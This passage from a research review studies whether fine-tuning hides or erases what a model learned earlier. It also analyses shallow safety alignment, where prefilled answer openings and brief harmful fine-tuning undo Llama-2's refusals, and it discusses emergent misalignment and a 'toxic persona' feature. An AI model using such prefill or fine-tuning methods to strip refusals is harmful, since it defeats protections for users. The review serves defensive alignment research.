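To undo the shift, the researchers edited the weights. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple changes, each of which turns one input pattern into one output pattern. The largest of these is called the top singular direction. The researchers removed it from the update to each of 112 matrices, which took away about 15% of a typical update (by squared size). The table shows the share of facts the model recalled before and after this edit.

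| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The edit restored most of the lost facts in both runs, including facts that further training on products had failed to bring back. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference, but that control is fairly weak, since random changes to a network's weights usually do little. Removing the second-largest direction would be a better test of whether the largest one is special.

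The edit also removed some of the new knowledge, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier point in training. To check this, the researchers compared the edited model with the unedited model from earlier in training, when it knew the same share of the new facts. For products at step 400, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts, and the earlier unedited model recalled 72%. The edit therefore did more than rewind training, but stopping training earlier would have preserved 17 of the 24 percentage points of recall that the edit restored.

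### When the damage lies elsewhere

Other experiments also suggest that a few strong changes can interfere with many old answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, taught PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models one odd text at a time. After learning that people associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model might also describe polluted water as vermilion. The effect was much weaker on questions about other themes, such as jobs. Discarding the largest weight updates reduced the effect while still letting the models learn the text. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, found that one to six directions in the output of small image networks accounted for 50% to 90% of forgetting, though this doesn't show that the old knowledge survives.

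Sometimes the opposite edit works. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, kept the strongest singular directions of each update and removed the many weak ones. Across 14 fine-tuned models, this recovered an average of 81% of the performance lost on tests where the models had got worse, while keeping 97% of the accuracy on the new task. They argue that the strong directions encode the new task and the weak ones are mostly noise that happens to damage other abilities.

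Timing may explain some of the difference, because a model that has finished learning a task may have little common shift left to remove. In the transformer with feedforward layers, the effect of removing the top direction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the common shift at the bottom of the collapse, but only 0.49 by the end of training. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the top direction still helped OLMo 2 after it had learned all the products.

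A shared change may also be impossible to remove afterwards. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained several models, including OLMo 2 1B, on Korean text and measured the rise in loss on English and code. Each training step slightly lowered the scores of tokens that the Korean text didn't contain, and the optimizer magnified these small changes into full-sized steps. Freezing the affected output weights during training prevented 31% of the forgetting in OLMo 2. But removing the weights' shared movement after training recovered less than 1%, apparently because other changes had compensated for it. The edit in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* avoided this problem because it didn't change the output weights.

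### Learning quickly and recovering old facts

The researchers suggest that the two runs with OLMo 2 show a trade-off. If the new facts follow a pattern, such as one kind of product usually coming from one kind of company, the model can learn them faster and make better guesses about similar facts. But the shared direction that captures the pattern also hides old facts, and training puts no pressure on the model to remove it while it remains useful. Arbitrary facts take longer to learn, but the model eventually has to rely on what distinguishes each one, which lets the old facts return.

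The results fit this idea. By step 80, the model trained on products had learned 46% of its new facts, while the model trained on invented people had learned only 3%. But the model that learned faster forgot less overall. At step 400, it still recalled 55% of the old facts, compared with 38% for the model trained on invented people, even though only the latter had shown any recovery.

The two sets of new facts also differed in size, the number of possible answers, and whether the model might have seen the names before. A cleaner test would use invented people in both runs and make the answers partly predictable in one, for example by correlating surnames with citizenship. The study also included only one pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, so it is unclear how often ordinary fine-tuning data would produce either outcome.

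All of these tests measure facts with a definite answer rather than dispositions such as refusing harmful requests. To extend them, researchers could fine-tune a chat model on harmless data, remove the top direction of each update, and check whether the model again refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

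## Whether hidden knowledge explains the asymmetry

Since later training can hide facts that a model still stores, it might hide the effects of post-training too. Post-training could then seem to vanish while pretraining seemed to persist, even if stage 3 had erased neither. The argument needs three premises:

1. Brief later fine-tuning mostly changes what a model can access, and does little to what it stores.
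2. Post-training mostly sets access. It selects among behaviours that the model stored in pretraining.
3. When stage 3 disturbs that setting, the model falls back on its pretrained default.

Premise 1 has good support for facts, as long as training is brief enough that little knowledge erodes. Premise 2 is plausible for refusals but more doubtful for skills. Premise 3 is the weakest, because the fallback seems to depend on the new data. If all three held, the effects of post-training would be easier to suppress than those of pretraining but not necessarily less durable, which differs from how people usually interpret the asymmetry.

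### The opening words of a refusal

The best-known evidence for premise 2 comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then gave the same requests to pretrained models without safety training, but wrote the first few words of each answer themselves. The table shows how often the models went on to give a harmful answer.

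| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, pretrained | Gemma 7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Pretraining had already taught these models how a refusal continues, so post-training only needed to teach them when to start one.

Post-training seems to take this shortcut. Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to chat models and their pretrained versions and compared the predictions at each token. The KL divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. They call this shallow safety alignment, and it leaves the model vulnerable to anything that changes the start of its answer. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully 42% of the time, rising to 57% with 40 tokens.

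A hypothetical example shows why such a small change can matter so much. Suppose a pretrained model opens its answer to a harmful request with a word like "Sure" 60% of the time, and that 90% of those answers and none of the others are harmful. The overall rate of harmful answers is then 54%. If post-training cuts the chance of that opening to 1% and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 0.9%. Stage 3 can bring it back to 54% just by restoring the opening, without teaching the model anything about the harmful subject.

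Fine-tuning attacks fit this picture. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The loss and the gradients were largest on the first few tokens, and so was the change in the model's predictions. They then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original ones, and only a weak penalty on later tokens. The rate after full training on the harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. After harmless training on summarizing conversations, it was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model summarized almost as well. (The Gemma chat model lost hardly any safety in harmless training either way, so it couldn't show the benefit.)

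Shallowness results from how developers usually train models, which they can change. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. The 40-token attack then succeeded 4.5% of the time instead of 57%, and the model lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference tuning nearly tripled the suppression of harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with the standard form. Premise 2 therefore describes common practice, and it may become less true as practice changes.

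A chat model may also represent more about safety than its answers show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes interrupting an answer partway through, inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and reading the model's activations there. A simple classifier could use these activations to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the task got easier as the answer got longer. The signal was much weaker on the tokens of the answer itself. This supports the distinction between storage and access, but it would support premise 2 only if the same signal existed before post-training.

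Whether shallowness extends beyond safety is less clear. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* claims that it does, but its measurements come from classification tasks, where the whole answer may be a label of a few tokens.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In an earlier study, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for the same thing inside the network. They trained small transformers to count letters in artificial strings. In the most revealing case, nearly all of the pretraining questions were about the number of a's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could either learn to count b's directly or keep counting a's and add one.

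Fine-tuning appears to have hidden the model's ability to count a's rather than erased it. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model gave wrong answers about a's, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the correct ones. A linear probe could also read the number of a's from the model's activations. Jain and colleagues call the small added change a wrapper because it surrounds the old ability without replacing it.

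They found something similar in models that wrote children's stories. These models had learned to write plot twists in pretraining, and fine-tuning had then discouraged them. The researchers retrained the models to write twists, along with a control model that had never seen any. Two of the six fine-tuned versions started with twists in 12% of their stories, the same as the control. After 30 steps of retraining, they reached 44% and 56%, while the control reached 31%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all of the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may rest on about 16 stories, and a gap of 25 points would be four stories. The loss on stories with twists is steadier evidence. It fell quickly in the fine-tuned models and never fell as low in the controls.

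These experiments support the premises less directly than they seem to. The data for counting b's had a built-in shortcut, which made a wrapper an easy solution. The wrapper was also most evident at learning rates about a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth, fine-tuning sometimes altered the underlying ability. The peak rate for supervised fine-tuning in the Olmo 3 recipe was a sixth of the pretraining peak, so real post-training may alter underlying abilities more. Jain and colleagues revived an old ability by training further on data that required it, so they didn't show that unrelated data in stage 3 removes a wrapper.

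### The biography experiment as a small asymmetry

The experiment with invented biographies shows a version of the asymmetry. After the third round of training, on new people, the model could no longer answer most of the old questions, but it still had nearly all of the facts from pretraining. It kept more of its earlier learning than its later learning, as one would expect from premises 1 and 2.

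But the two kinds of learning differed in more than their timing. The model learned 600,000 separate facts in pretraining, then a single way of using them in question-answering training. Zheng and colleagues also used an initial learning rate of 10⁻³ for pretraining and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for question answering. Steps multiplied by learning rate, a crude measure of how far training could move the weights, was about 250 times as large for pretraining. We can't tell from this result whether the facts lasted because they came first, because they were facts, or because the model was trained on them so much more heavily.

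The experiment does not illustrate premise 3 either. The third round also consisted of questions and answers, so it did not train the model to go back to writing biographies. The pattern of the new questions probably overrode that of the old ones.

It also leaves open whether the question-answering ability disappeared or was itself only hidden. One could test this by comparing how quickly two copies of the model learn to answer the old questions, one taken from the end of pretraining and one from after the collapse. Both would have the facts, but only the second would have been trained to use them. Zheng and colleagues did retrain copies from both periods, but they report accuracy after a full pass through the data, which doesn't show which copy learned faster.

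### If refusals come back, post-training was stored too

The result with ten refusals is hard to use as evidence that pretraining is more durable. If ten examples restored the safety training, the model had still stored it. Stage 2 learning would then have survived just as stage 1 learning does, and the asymmetry would only be in what the model expresses.

The ten examples may instead have taught the model to refuse again from scratch. In that case the safety training might have been lost, but refusing would be so easy to learn that post-training could hardly have added much, which is premise 2. So the result fits the argument on either reading, but it doesn't show whether the safety training survived.

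Huang and colleagues found that models relearned faster after longer safety training, which is better evidence that post-training leaves something behind. The same happened with favourable and unfavourable film reviews and with emergent misalignment, even though the models in each comparison began relearning with about the same score. The emergent misalignment result is worrying in practice because a few steps of training on bad data could bring back misbehaviour that harmless training had seemed to remove.

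The best reply is to concede the point. The hidden-knowledge argument explains why stage 3 affects the expression of stage 2 learning so much more than the expression of stage 1 learning. This difference is real and matters to anyone who relies on a chat model to refuse, but it is not evidence that the weights retain pretraining more firmly. Showing that would require measuring the traces of both stages in the same way, and the savings in Huang and colleagues' models are evidence about only one of them.

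### What a model falls back on

Even if stage 3 disturbs access, premise 3 still needs a reason why the model would return to its pretrained default instead of adopting the pattern of the new data. In the following invented example, a model has three ways to respond to a harmful request. Stage 2 multiplies the weight on refusing by 100, and the percentages then adjust to add up to 100.

| | Refuse | Comply | Continue the text |
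|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| After stage 2 | 91.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Stage 3 cancels the factor of 100 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Stage 3 also multiplies complying by 10 | 1.6% | 93.8% | 4.7% |

The model returns to its default only if stage 3 cancels the earlier adjustment without adding a new one, and real fine-tuning data nearly always adds one.

Some studies do report a return to the pretrained model's behavior. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a pretrained model, its chat version, and a copy of the chat version fine-tuned on insecure code. The chat version gave a harmful passage a much lower probability than the pretrained model did, while the fine-tuned copy gave it about the same probability as the pretrained model. But almost any damage to the chat training would have raised that probability, so Bach and colleagues' broader comparison of predictions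 is better evidence.

Other results point to different fallbacks. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning five models on harmful data lowered their probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. In the later layers, predictions of agreement and computer code replaced predictions of a refusal, which looks like the pattern of the new data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a third possibility. It identifies an internal feature, called the "toxic persona", that became more active after GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. If the model acquired the persona in pretraining, fine-tuning selected something that pretraining had stored but that was not the model's default.

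Shallow alignment suggests the best defence of premise 3. If post-training barely changed the later tokens of a harmful answer, they are still close to what the pretrained model would have written, so stage 3 needs to supply only the opening. An answer that begins "Sure, here is" may take its first words from the new data and the rest from pretraining. This would explain why fine-tuned models can resemble the pretrained model in some tests while still answering like an assistant. The argument works well for refusals, but not for a model that becomes worse at mathematics or ignores a word limit, because the opening words matter less in those cases.

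The data can also supply the default directly. In de la Fuente and Conmy's work, the original Qwen model's answers did this, though that model was a finished chat model, not a pretrained one. Tice and colleagues found almost no return to the old default in their own models. So premise 3 seems to hold when the new data favours the old default or leaves most of the answer alone, but it isn't a general rule.

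### Skills that post-training adds

Premise 2 also seems to leave out much of what post-training is now used for. Developers use long reinforcement learning runs to teach models mathematics, programming and tool use, and it is not obvious that pretraining had already stored these abilities.

The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay from the time of Claude 3.7, rejects the word "superficial" but keeps much of the idea. It argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already in the model. Its best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems achieved far better results than earlier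 training on up to 14.3 million worked examples. A model that improves so much from so few problems probably already had most of what it needed.

Interconnects also accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. Reinforcement learning shows why, because it can reinforce only answers that the model produces. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and makes 64 attempts at each problem, it will solve about 6% of them. Training on those solutions makes success more common, and the model can then start to solve harder problems. After many rounds, it may solve problems that the pretrained model would almost never have solved, perhaps by combining skills that pretraining had taught only separately.

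A defender of the argument can narrow premise 2 to the parts of post-training that fade quickly. This is reasonable but risks becoming circular, unless an independent test, such as relearning, can distinguish selected behaviour from new skills. Researchers could take the Qwen model whose gains in mathematics disappeared after training on news-style passages, train it and its pretrained version on the same small set of solved problems, then test both on different problems. If both improved equally fast, the solved problems would be drawing out an ability stored during pretraining, and stage 2 would have left no detectable trace. If the post-trained model improved much faster, it would have kept something that stage 2 had added, which would support premise 1 but count against premise 2.

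### An experiment that could decide

The fair comparison described earlier, in which two copies of a model learn the same material in different stages, would show whether timing affects what the models express after stage 3. To find out whether timing affects what they store, the experiment also needs a third copy that never learns the material, a test of relearning, and probes of the models' activations.

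An arbitrary rule would work better than ordinary refusals, because a model can learn the general rule behind ordinary refusals from a few examples. The researchers could invent 1,000 companies, pick 500 at random, and teach the model to decline questions about those and answer questions about the rest. After stage 3, they would retrain each copy on half of the companies and test it on the other half. Nothing in the first half would reveal which questions to decline in the second, so a copy that had lost the list would do no better than the one that never had it. An arbitrary list makes the behaviour partly a matter of remembering facts, so the experiment should also include ordinary refusals and measure how quickly each copy relearns them.

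| Stage 2 copy after stage 3, compared with the stage 1 copy | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Shows the behaviour just as often | Timing alone doesn't cause the asymmetry |
| Shows it less often, but recovers just as well | Stage 3 hid the behaviour |
| Shows it less often, and recovers no better than the untaught copy | Stage 3 erased the behaviour |

Savings would quantify the last two rows. If the untaught copy needed 100 steps to learn to refuse reliably, the stage 1 copy 10 and the stage 2 copy 12, the savings would be 90% and 88%, so the two stages would have left nearly equal traces. If the stage 2 copy instead needed 95 steps, its savings would be only 5%.

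The probes also need to be run on the untaught copy, since a probe can learn a distinction that the model never used. Their position matters too, because a probe on the ordinary tokens of an answer would have missed most of the signal that *Any-Depth Alignment* found at the inserted marker.

Several studies have parts of this design. Sam and colleagues also probed their models. The earlier the safety data started in pretraining, the better a probe on the final layer could separate safe from harmful text, especially when the data included the harmful-content tag. But the earliest start had not produced the safest answers under ordinary sampling, so probe results and behavior can rank the same models differently. One group of models had seen only safe text in pretraining, but it could not serve as an untaught control because every model then learned to refuse in instruction tuning.

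*Similar Models Learn Differently* cleanly tests whether the last part of the pretraining text prepares a model to keep its refusals, but it doesn't change when the refusal training happens.

De la Fuente and Conmy compared two versions of Qwen3-32B that another team had trained to apply a philosophy of impermanence. One had learned it only from example answers, and the other had first trained on documents about it. When both then went through the same harmless training, the first lost as much as 88% of the improvement in its behaviour, and the second lost at most 39%. These results come from one run of each version, and the second version had more training on the subject. Both also started from a finished chat model, so the training on documents came after the usual stage 1.

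Feng and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of timing, because they moved a fixed amount of music between the stages and kept stage 3 the same. But they measured only the loss, which can't distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. Jain and colleagues used tests that could help distinguish them (relearning, probes and an untaught control), but only for abilities from pretraining. The two designs would be easy to combine, since Feng and colleagues' smaller models have only 135 million weights. After the chemistry training, one could retrain each model on a tenth of the music, alongside a model that had never been trained on any, and measure how quickly the loss fell on the rest.
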